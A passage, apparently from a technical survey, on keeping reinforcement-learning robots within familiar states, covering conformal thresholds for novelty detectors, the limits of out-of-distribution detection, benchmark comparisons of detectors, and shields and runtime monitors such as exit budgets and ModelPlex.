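None of these scores has a natural threshold. Conformal calibration sets one from the scores of familiar examples held out from the model's training. If engineers accept false alarms in a fraction α of familiar cases and have n such scores, the threshold is the score with rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 99 scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because 0.95 × 100 = 95.

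If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (leaving ties aside). It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the probability of exceeding it is 5%. Because this argument uses only ranks, it holds for any distribution of scores, even if the world model is poor.

Stricter levels need more examples. With 99 scores and a level of 0.5%, the rule sets the threshold at the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold would have to be infinite. A level of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples.

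The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 9%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives bounds on this rate that hold with high probability for the calibration set in use. With these bounds, the detector raises fewer alarms, so it may miss more unfamiliar states.

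### No bound on misses

Calibrating the alarm on familiar data does not limit how often it misses unfamiliar states. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the guarantee for outlier detection limits only false positives, and how well outliers are detected depends on the score. Even a random score would satisfy a 5% limit, raising the alarm in 5% of familiar cases and 5% of all others. If the encoder maps black ice to the same latent states as wet tarmac, a score based on the latent state also misses the ice 95% of the time, even though the guarantee holds.

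Engineers who have examples of hazards can instead set the threshold to limit missed hazards. With 99 labelled hazards, they set it at the fifth smallest score. A new hazard then has a 5% probability of scoring below the threshold, if it is exchangeable with the 99. This probability does not apply to kinds of hazard that nobody has recorded. The threshold may also conflict with the one set from familiar data. If the familiar data require a threshold of at least 0.8 and the hazards require one of at most 0.6, no single threshold satisfies both limits, and the engineers need a better score.

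Prashant and colleagues nevertheless state a guarantee that their detector flags novel transitions with probability 1 − δ, for a chosen δ. The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it with the current state as an additional input. They run the trained agent in its training environment, collect the reconstruction errors of all five networks, sort them, and set the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. A transition counts as novel if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

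With δ = 0.05, about 95% of familiar errors lie above this threshold. A single network's errors on novel transitions exceed it at least as often, provided that the network reconstructs novel transitions no better than familiar ones. The calibration data can't test this condition because they contain only familiar transitions, and Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Requiring all five errors to be high also weakens the bound. Each network has, on average, a 5% chance of an error below the threshold, so the chance that at least one of the five errors is below it may be as high as 25%. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 75%.

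The same calculation applies to familiar transitions, so at this setting the detector would raise false alarms on at least 75% of them. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks to reduce false alarms. In their experiments, they measure how well the detector separates novel from familiar transitions across all thresholds, but they do not test the guarantee at any particular δ.

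The method also assumes that the calibration errors represent the training environment well, although they come from consecutive steps that depend on one another. Each network approximates the possible next states with a Gaussian. The networks learn transitions under one fixed policy and do not receive the action as an input, so if a shield replaced the agent's action, the resulting transition might look novel even if the robot had often taken that action in other data.

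### False alarms over a whole episode

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step sounds low, but an episode has many steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

More than 99% of ordinary deliveries would then include a false alarm, and the average delivery would include five. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in an episode at 5% requires a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 per step, and a conformal threshold at that level needs almost 10,000 calibration scores.

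In practice, alarms cluster because consecutive states resemble each other. If every false alarm lasted for 50 steps, a 1% rate would still give five alarm steps per delivery on average, but they would fall in only about 10% of deliveries. The per-step rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often alarms interrupt the robot.

The dependence between neighbouring steps also breaks the conformal argument for single steps, since the steps are not exchangeable. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this problem. The simplest way is to record the highest score in each of 99 familiar runs and set the alarm threshold at the 95th smallest of these maxima. A new run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of raising any alarm, regardless of how its steps depend on each other.

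Seo and colleagues found that this version misses too many novel transitions, because one noisy score can determine a run's maximum. They instead take each run's 95th-percentile score and apply the rank rule to those values. For the simulated car, they had 500 calibration runs, so the threshold was the 476th smallest value. A new familiar run then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps above the threshold, which still allows 25 false alarms in a 500-step run. For a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, they had only 30 calibration runs and relaxed both error levels from 5% to 10%.

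### A threshold that adapts

Exchangeability fails when the world changes after calibration. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold while the system is running. At step t, the threshold is the value that a fraction 1 − α_t of the calibration scores do not exceed. Let err_t be 1 if the new score exceeds it and 0 otherwise. For a target rate α and a step size ρ, the update is

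α_{t+1} = α_t + ρ(α − err_t).

An exceedance lowers α_t and so raises the threshold, and every other step lowers the threshold slightly. Over T steps, the share of exceedances differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + ρ)/(Tρ).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. If α_t falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite and no score can exceed it, while if α_t rises above 1, every score does, and in either case the next update moves α_t back. So α_t always stays between −ρ and 1 + ρ, and adding up the updates shows that the share of exceedances can't drift far from its target. In predictions of stock-market volatility, the method kept its error rate close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

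For a single delivery, the guarantee can be weak. With α and α₁ at 0.05 and ρ at 0.005, the bound after 500 steps is 0.38, so the exceedance rate could be as high as 43%. After 100,000 steps the bound is 0.002. Increasing ρ to 0.05 lowers the 500-step bound to 0.04 but makes the threshold swing more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that suitably shrinking step sizes preserve the long-run rate for bounded scores and let the threshold settle if the data stop changing. However, a small step makes the threshold respond slowly to a sudden frost.

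An adaptive threshold has a more basic flaw as a novelty alarm, because it holds the alarm rate at α however unfamiliar the states are. Suppose the robot moves onto ice and every score is now higher than any in the calibration set. With α at 0.05 and ρ at 0.05, the detector raises an alarm on each of the first two steps. This lowers α_t to −0.045, which makes the threshold infinite, so the next 19 steps pass without an alarm. After that, the detector raises one alarm every 20 steps, which is the target rate, even though the robot is on ice at every step.

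Cao and Bansal avoid this by using the adaptive threshold as a margin of error instead of an alarm. The score is the distance between the predicted and observed latent states, and the threshold becomes the radius of a region around the next prediction. Their filter evaluates an action by the worst latent state in that region, so it becomes more conservative as errors grow. They cap the radius at a value calibrated on whole runs to keep the region from including latent states far from any plausible one.

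With the settings from their simulated robot arm, Cao and Bansal's theorem implies at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the capped radius on at most about a third of the steps in a 500-step run. This bound requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and they note that this condition can fail once the filter starts to intervene. On a slippery street that no calibration run included, the long-run guarantee would still hold for the uncapped radius, but not for the capped radius that the filter uses.

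## How often novelty detectors fail

Calibration limits how often a detector raises false alarms on familiar data. How often it misses novel data depends on the kind of novelty, and no detector can do well on every kind.

### Why no score catches everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that if a test scores one input at a time and different inputs can share a score, it does no better than chance on some new distribution of inputs. On that distribution, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of the novel inputs.

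The proof relies on a score reducing a many-dimensional input to a single number, so different sets of inputs can have the same distribution of scores. In one example, the familiar data form a round Gaussian cloud, and the score is their true log density, which depends only on distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line through the centre, at its original distance, leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

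This example is less serious for a confined agent than it looks, because every point on the line could also have come from the cloud. If the states there are known, the bound p + Tη still holds, since it requires accurate estimates at each known pair regardless of how often the agent visits that pair. A confined agent needs an alarm for inputs that familiar data never contain. The true density would be a perfect novelty score for these inputs, since it is zero for every novel input and positive for every familiar one.

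Nobody has the true density, and a tiny error in an estimate can make it useless for detecting novelty. Suppose a million familiar situations are equally likely and another 10,000 never occur. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the impossible situations gives each of them a probability of one in a million and leaves each familiar situation with 0.99 in a million. It therefore ranks every impossible situation as more likely than every familiar one, but its average log probability on familiar data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 impossible situations, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average falls by 0.0001, which an ordinary check of the model's quality would hardly detect.

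### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm can find a good detector from familiar examples alone. The paper defines detection as learnable if, for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible within its class of detectors as the number of examples grows. If all pairs are permitted, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different detectors.

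The difficulty comes from the unknown share of novel cases in deployment, α. A detector with false-alarm rate F and miss rate M has an error rate of

(1 − α)F + αM,

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The algorithm never sees novel data, so it can't adjust the detector to α and has to settle for one such line.

Suppose black ice and wet tarmac produce identical images. A detector that raises false alarms on 5% of wet tarmac then misses 95% of the ice. If a fraction α of cases are ice, never raising an alarm has an error rate of α, and always raising one has an error rate of 1 − α. The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of these two. It rises until α is 0.5 and then falls, so it is not a linear function of α. At α = 0.9, the 5% detector is wrong in 86% of cases, while one that always raises an alarm is wrong in 10%.

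Detection can fail even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap, because a limited number of examples may not determine where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, separation alone is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

When a robot has a perfect decoder and a finite number of hidden states, a list of recorded inputs is enough to detect novelty. The detector raises an alarm on any input not on the list, so it never misses a novel one. Its false-alarm rate is the total probability of the familiar inputs not yet recorded, which falls as the list grows.

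Detection can also succeed if all inputs lie within a bounded range and there is a gap, meaning that every novel input is more than some distance τ from every possible familiar one. An engineer who knows τ can accept inputs within τ of a recorded one and raise an alarm on the rest. This again produces no misses, and the false alarm rate falls toward zero as the recordings fill the familiar region. As in metric-E3, filling that region can take an enormous number of recordings when the inputs have many dimensions. The gap also has to exist in the input the detector receives, so ice that looks almost like wet tarmac is much harder to detect than a courtyard full of sheep. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection can succeed when novel inputs lie close to the familiar data.

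They also consider familiar data that come from one of a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly if, for each distribution, a single detector can come as close as desired to both the lowest possible error on familiar data and the lowest possible miss rate against every permitted kind of novelty. Engineers have to specify the permitted kinds of novelty before they can check this condition.

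*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, the usual definition requires a single number of examples to be enough for every problem in a class, while the weaker one lets the number vary from problem to problem. This is consistent with the experience that detectors often work reasonably well. The result is less useful for a safety proof, because engineers who don't know which novelty they face can't tell whether they have collected enough data.

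### House numbers that looked likelier than dogs

An experiment damaged confidence in density as a score before any of these theorems appeared. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for any image, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It then assigned higher densities, on average, to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new photographs of animals and vehicles 3.464, where a lower figure means a likelier image. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

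An alarm for low density would therefore have missed the house numbers, because the model assigned them higher density than photographs of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and a model trained on clothing assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes. The effect was not symmetric, since Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

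One explanation is that the single most likely outcome may almost never occur. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is about 3 in 10 trillion, and nearly all actual sequences have around 75 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes raising an alarm when an input's density is either unusually high or unusually low. This works in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between generative models.

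Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that the source of the animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a picture of a house number, so the true density of such a picture is zero and Glow's estimate is wrong. They concede that nobody can test this. In their view, the two-sided alarm helps because it compensates for a known error in the model.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that a model that fits familiar data better can be worse at detecting novelty. They described the internal features of a photograph classifier with one bell-shaped cluster per class, then gradually replaced the clusters' measured shapes with round ones. At every step, the fit to familiar data got worse and detection of novel images got better. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view that model error is to blame,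 because a model can improve on most of the data while getting worse in the small regions that matter for detection. But it means that engineers can't choose a density model for a detector by how well it fits the recordings.

### Detectors that reuse a trained network

Li and colleagues mainly criticise the common practice of training a classifier and then using its features or confidence to detect novelty. Like the X-ray classifier described earlier, such a network is not trained to learn what separates its classes from everything else. In one test, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

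AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. For the dogs, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537.

Confidence scores fail in a different way, because a network can give low confidence to a familiar image that shows two objects and high confidence to an unfamiliar one. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average across 14 image classifiers. A language model that classifies how two sentences relate was 96% accurate on familiar text but missed over 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

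Larger models improve novelty detection only slowly. To estimate the best result any score could get from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and novel examples, although a real detector never has novel examples to train on. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on the hardest image set. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they weighted all features equally, including those irrelevant to the novelty at hand. Keeping only the relevant features improved the Mahalanobis score's performance by over 10 points on average, but selecting the best features for one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect.

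Showing the network some novel examples in training has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A world model learns to predict what happens next, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but the argument about uncertainty probably does, at least in part. With unlimited familiar data, a model's epistemic uncertainty can vanish, even for novel inputs. In a test with three classes, detection based on an approximation of this uncertainty got worse as the training set grew. For a confined agent, more exploration inside the region could therefore make novelty harder to detect at the region's edge. Large networks may stay far from this limit, because many different networks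 can fit the same recordings and still disagree on other inputs, but this is not guaranteed.

### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In tests on agents, detector performance depended heavily on the type of fault. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues used LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land. The state consists of eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and there are four actions. The same trained policy flew the spacecraft in every episode. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then tested each of nine faults in 20 episodes of 500 steps. Each fault began at step 166, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

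Six of the detectors use the scores described earlier: Mahalanobis distance, density, reconstruction error, ensemble disagreement, cumulative sum, and prediction error measured to the nearest sampled prediction (PEDM). The seventh summarises a moving window of recent steps with statistics such as averages and slopes. The eighth, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly runs that start from similar states move apart.

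Besides AUROC, Mittag and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They lower the threshold until 95% of the steps after the fault's onset raise an alarm, then measure the percentage of normal steps that also raise one. A detector no better than chance scores about 95%. Li and colleagues instead hold the false-alarm rate fixed and count the misses, although both measures have nearly the same name in the literature. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm at its calibrated threshold.

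| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in all readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Broken correlations | Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and spread out | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
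| Stuck engine | The craft keeps repeating one action | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | Readings are several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Changed effect of one action | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

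Faults that produce strange readings are easy to detect. Detection is harder when each reading looks plausible but the fault changes how readings depend on earlier readings or on the actions, as hidden ice does. When only the main engine's effect changed, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

That last result is partly due to the benchmark's labels, which mark every step after the onset as faulty, even those when the main engine was off and nothing had changed. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that picked out exactly those steps would score only about 0.65. PEDM's score of 0.636 may understate how well it ranked the affected steps, but PEDM still raised no alarm.

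Averages over the nine faults give a different picture depending on the measure:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
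| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM has the best AUROC but the slowest alarm. Its average delay is 272 steps, with an episode without an alarm counted as 334, so the alarm often never came. At ten time steps a second, a delivery robot moving at one metre per second would travel 27 metres during that delay. The alarm is slow because Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in the held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

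Suppose one step in 10,000 is novel. A detector that flags 95% of novel steps and 38% of familiar ones then raises about 4,000 false alarms for every true one.

A short delay does not always mean that a detector works well, because any alarm after the onset counts, even one that would have come without the fault. When one action's effect changed, the cumulative sum was the fastest detector, at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.47 was slightly worse than guessing.

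Scores also drift during normal episodes, which can make a detector look better than it is. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812 at telling the late part of an episode from the early part in fault-free episodes. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode. This lowered the detector's average score from 0.901 to 0.539.

The size of the change also matters. In the scaled-dynamics test, each movement was 2.2 times its usual size, and PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.927. With movements only 15% larger than usual, its AUROC was 0.608 and its false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 70%. If a robot's brakes are slowly wearing out, its movements may stay only slightly larger than usual for a long time.

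Mittag and colleagues used only one environment and one policy, so their ranking of detectors is not much use outside this benchmark. They present it as a worked example. Aljaafari and colleagues tested PEDM on a cart that balances a pole, with noise that carries over from one step to the next. PEDM's AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.66, while their own detector, which uses just two window statistics, scored 0.77 to 0.96. On a simulated reaching arm with severe changes to the actions, the body or the forces on it, the order mostly reversed. PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of five faults, and the two-statistic detector never exceeded 0.72.

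### One detector, silent and then too loud

The benchmark scores its detectors after each episode has ended. Cao and Bansal connected detectors to filters that could override a robot's actions, and found that ensemble disagreement could miss novel states or flag familiar ones. In the slippery zone described earlier, disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, because the networks had all learned from the same recordings, which didn't include the zone, and predicted the same wrong speed.

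A second existing method, ACoFi, failed in the same zone for a related reason. It compares a learned estimate of future safety with an updated estimate that comes partly from the same learned functions. Because both estimates were learned from the faulty world model, they could match while being wrong about the road. The warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

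In a simulated arm task, a detector based on disagreement between networks instead raised too many alarms. The arm had to pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal made the world model less accurate by halving or doubling the time step it had learned, or by feeding it camera images several steps old. Under these conditions, Seo and colleagues' UNISafe filter, which treats high disagreement as unsafe, had the fewest failures of all the methods. But it raised the alarm so often that the arm kept switching to its safety policy and stalled, leaving many tasks unfinished. Cao and Bansal suspect that the richer images and many kinds of contact made the networks disagree more, though they did not test this.

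The proposed remedy is the filter described earlier, which measures the world model's error directly, as the gap between predicted and observed latent states, and becomes more cautious as this gap grows. With the altered time steps and delayed images, it completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter that does not adapt. However, it left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions, because the arm's ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

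They repeated the comparison on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Four filters each processed 20 recordings of failed throws and 20 of successful ones under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the error-based filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the other two prevented hardly any. When the camera images were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the error-based filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed in the example they show, perhaps because old images are still familiar.

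In these hardware runs, the arm replayed recorded commands instead of choosing new actions from what it saw. UNISafe therefore could not stall as it did in the simulation, and the runs don't show how any of the filters would perform over a long working day.

The error-based filter can react only after the model makes a mistake, so it depends on small errors coming before the harmful one, as they did when the dustpan began to tilt. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive and say it gives no formal safety guarantee. The filter also lets the robot enter unfamiliar states, and becomes more cautious once predictions go wrong there. A confined agent would have to flag an unfamiliar state before entering it.

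All of this evidence comes from image and text datasets, small simulations and one type of robot arm. Researchers chose most of the faults and knew when each one began. None of the experiments involved months of outdoor robot work, so they don't measure how often unplanned novelty appears there or what share of it a detector would catch.

### Familiar, safe and correctly modelled

Confinement depends on whether the agent's world model is accurate at the next state and action, but a novelty detector measures whether they resemble past data. The model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs or inaccurate on familiar ones, and these two mismatches have very different consequences for a proof.

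A familiar input may be wrongly modelled. The slippery street looks like any other, and a delayed image is an ordinary image at the wrong time. The verifier then relies on estimates that are false. Let u be the probability that a run reaches an unknown pair, and m the probability that the detector passes it as known. The bound on the probability of a violation becomes

p + Tη + um.

In the example district with 1,000 rare situations, 3.7% of deliveries contained one that the robot had never seen. If each of those deliveries involves an unknown pair and the detector catches 95% of them, *um* is about 0.0019, and adding it nearly doubles the earlier bound of 0.002. If the detector misses 60%, as the confidence scores did with novel images, *um* is 0.022, which is larger than the rest of the bound.

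Familiar inputs can also be dangerous, even when the model makes no error. Of the 3,000 simulated runs from which Cao and Bansal's arm learned, 1,286 ended in failure, so toppling vases were familiar inputs. A novelty detector should not flag them. The safety specification has to mark such states as violations, and the verifier includes them in p.

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. A detector can raise the same alarm for a repainted gate as for a missing bridge. Li and colleagues argue that a model should cope with many such changes, like noisy images or pictures from a different hospital, instead of flagging them. Training a classifier to be unsure about unusual images improved detection in most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects under altered conditions by more than 10 points.

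These false alarms do not increase the bound, because confinement already counts every unknown state as a failure. But they stop the robot at gates it could have passed, and if engineers raise the threshold to get the parcels delivered, m will increase.

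## Shields that keep the agent among known states

Even a perfect novelty detector can raise its alarm too late. Suppose the delivery robot starts down a ramp that is too steep for its brakes, and its recordings cover only the upper half of the ramp. The detector correctly raises no alarm on the upper half, where every state is known. It raises one at the halfway point, but by then every action takes the robot into unknown states. The robot could have stayed in the explored region only by not starting down the ramp.

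*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) considers a planner that looks H steps ahead and accepts only actions that are common in its data. For every H, the paper constructs a problem in which this planner enters a trap that closes at step H + 1, even though it has perfect models of the world and the data distribution.

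### Deleting the states that lead out

Confinement therefore needs a controlled-invariant set, in which every state has at least one action that is sure to keep the agent in the set. (The closed sets of Roderick and colleagues are a version of this for state-action pairs.) The explored region as a whole rarely has this property, but a simple algorithm finds the largest part of it that does:

1. Start with all known states that do not violate the safety rule.
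2. Delete each state that has no action sure to lead to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that are sure to stay in what remains.

A shield is a runtime check that enforces step 4 by replacing any proposed action that the step doesn't allow. With N states, at most N rounds can delete a state, so the algorithm always stops. It also never deletes a state that belongs to a controlled-invariant set within the starting states. While the whole set remains, each of its states has an action that keeps the agent in the set, so none of them can be the first deleted.

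Suppose the robot knows three states. At A it can stay or go to B. At B it can go to A or C. At C it has only one action, which leads to B with probability 0.9 and to an unknown state with probability 0.1.

The first round deletes C, because its only action might lead out. A and B remain, since the robot can stay at A and can go from B to A. The second round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

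| State | Action | Possible next states | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | A | Permits |
| A | Go to B | B | Permits |
| B | Go to A | A | Permits |
| B | Go to C | C | Forbids |

A detector that only checks whether the next state is known would allow the move from B to C, because C is known. If roadworks close the way from B to A, B has no permitted action left after the first round deletes C, so the second round deletes B. The robot can then only stay at A, where it is safe but delivers nothing.

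In the algorithm, "sure" means sure according to the estimated model, and a transition that never appeared in the data may still be possible. Under that model, a shielded robot leaves the set with probability zero, so p is 0 and the bound p + Tη becomes Tη, which is 0.001 with the earlier figures of T = 100 and η = 0.00001. The bound now holds for every policy, because it depends only on which actions the shield permits. Once the shield has been verified, engineers can therefore retrain the agent's neural network without repeating the proof. States that the detector wrongly passes as known still add the term um.

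### An exit budget

Requiring certainty that the agent will stay among known states may rule out every state. If a gust of wind has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the robot out of the known set from any state, the first round deletes every state. The alternative is an exit budget, which limits the total probability of leaving the known set during a run.

The calculation starts with the smallest probability of leaving that any policy can achieve from each state:

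v_t(s) = min_a Σ_j P̂(j | s, a) · v_{t+1}(j).

Here v is 1 outside the permitted states, and 0 inside them once the run is over. The recursion is the same as the one for the failure probability f_t, except that it uses the most cautious action instead of the policy's own. In the example, v is 0 at A and B. It is 0.1 at C, because if the robot gets back to B, it can return to A and stay there.

Limiting the extra risk of each action separately does not guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run. A limit of 0.1 per action would permit the move from B to C every time, and a robot that made 20 such trips would leave the known states with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a widely used kind of shield has this flaw because it compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available in the current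 state.

A shield that keeps a running total of the risk avoids the problem in this example. Suppose the budget is 0.15. The first trip to C uses 0.1. A second trip would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, since the robot can make it only if it returned from the first. The total of 0.19 would exceed the budget, so the shield permits one trip to C and then keeps the robot at A and B.

The exit budget is harder to track when chance decides where the robot goes. Suppose the robot may leave the known states with probability at most 0.5, and traffic sends it down a left or a right street with equal probability. Each street has a safe lane and a shortcut that always leads to an unknown state. A robot that would take the shortcut on only one of the streets stays within the budget, but a robot that would take it on both is certain to leave the known states. On either street, the shield can't observe what the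 robot would have done on the other. If it permits both shortcuts, a robot that would take both exceeds the budget. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot that would have taken only that shortcut and stayed within the budget.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state problem in which no shield can both guarantee the budget and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a budget of zero, a shield can do both.

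One solution is to divide the budget among the possible outcomes in advance. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with a remaining risk budget. On average, the budget after a step must approximately equal the budget before it, and some policy must be able to stay approximately within the new budget. In the example, the budget of 0.5 could become 1 on the left street and 0 on the right, which permits only the left shortcut. However, this budget limits discounted cost, so late exits add little to the total, as in MOReL. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds safety information to the state. It gives strict guarantees during and after learning, but the part of the model that matters for safety must be known.

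Heck and colleagues instead build a list of permitted choices from the agent's own behaviour. They start with only the safest actions. After each episode, they go through the choices the agent proposed and add each one only if the riskiest policy allowed by the longer list would still meet the budget. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode on. An early, useless choice can take up budget that a later, useful one needs. They also prove that the updates have to wait until the episode ends, because updating the list at every step can let through a policy that breaks the budget, even though each list on its own is safe.

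With an exit budget b, the bound on the violation probability becomes b + Tη + um. A larger budget lets the robot do more, but every increase in b raises the bound by the same amount.

### Checking that the world still fits the proof

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield as a game between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which determines what happens next. The system's winning region contains every state from which it can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The deletion algorithm finds the same set if chance outcomes are treated as the environment's moves.

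One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. This threshold was computed from the flow rates and the three-second rule by solving a game with 602 states, rather than set by hand.

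The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking choices also works with a trained policy whose inner workings nobody understands. With this method, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The shield needs only a coarse description of the tank, as long as the description allows everything the real tank can do. If the real tank does something that the description excludes, such as filling at 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer applies. This case counts as a win for the system in the game, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the description.

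*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this gap with runtime checks that compare the real system with the verified model. Mitsch and Platzer also use the example of a water tank, whose level x must stay at or below m. The controller measures x at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f. They prove that the tank never overflows if f is at most (m − x)/ε, because the level can then rise no higher than m before the next measurement.

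Monitoring the safety rule can't prevent an overflow, because the rule fails only after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex derives three other monitors from the proof. Suppose m is 100 litres, x is 99 litres and ε is 2 seconds, so that f can be at most 0.5 litres per second, and the controller chooses 0.4.

- The controller monitor checks the choice before the valve moves. It accepts 0.4 because this is below 0.5.
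- The model monitor checks afterwards whether the model can explain what happened. After two seconds, the level should be 99.8 litres. A reading of 100.1 shows that the real tank doesn't fit the model, but the water is already over the edge.
- The prediction monitor checks in advance whether a deviation of a stated size could do harm. If the real flow may exceed the chosen one by 0.15, the level could reach 99 + 2 × 0.55 = 100.1 litres, so the monitor rejects 0.4 and a safe action replaces it.

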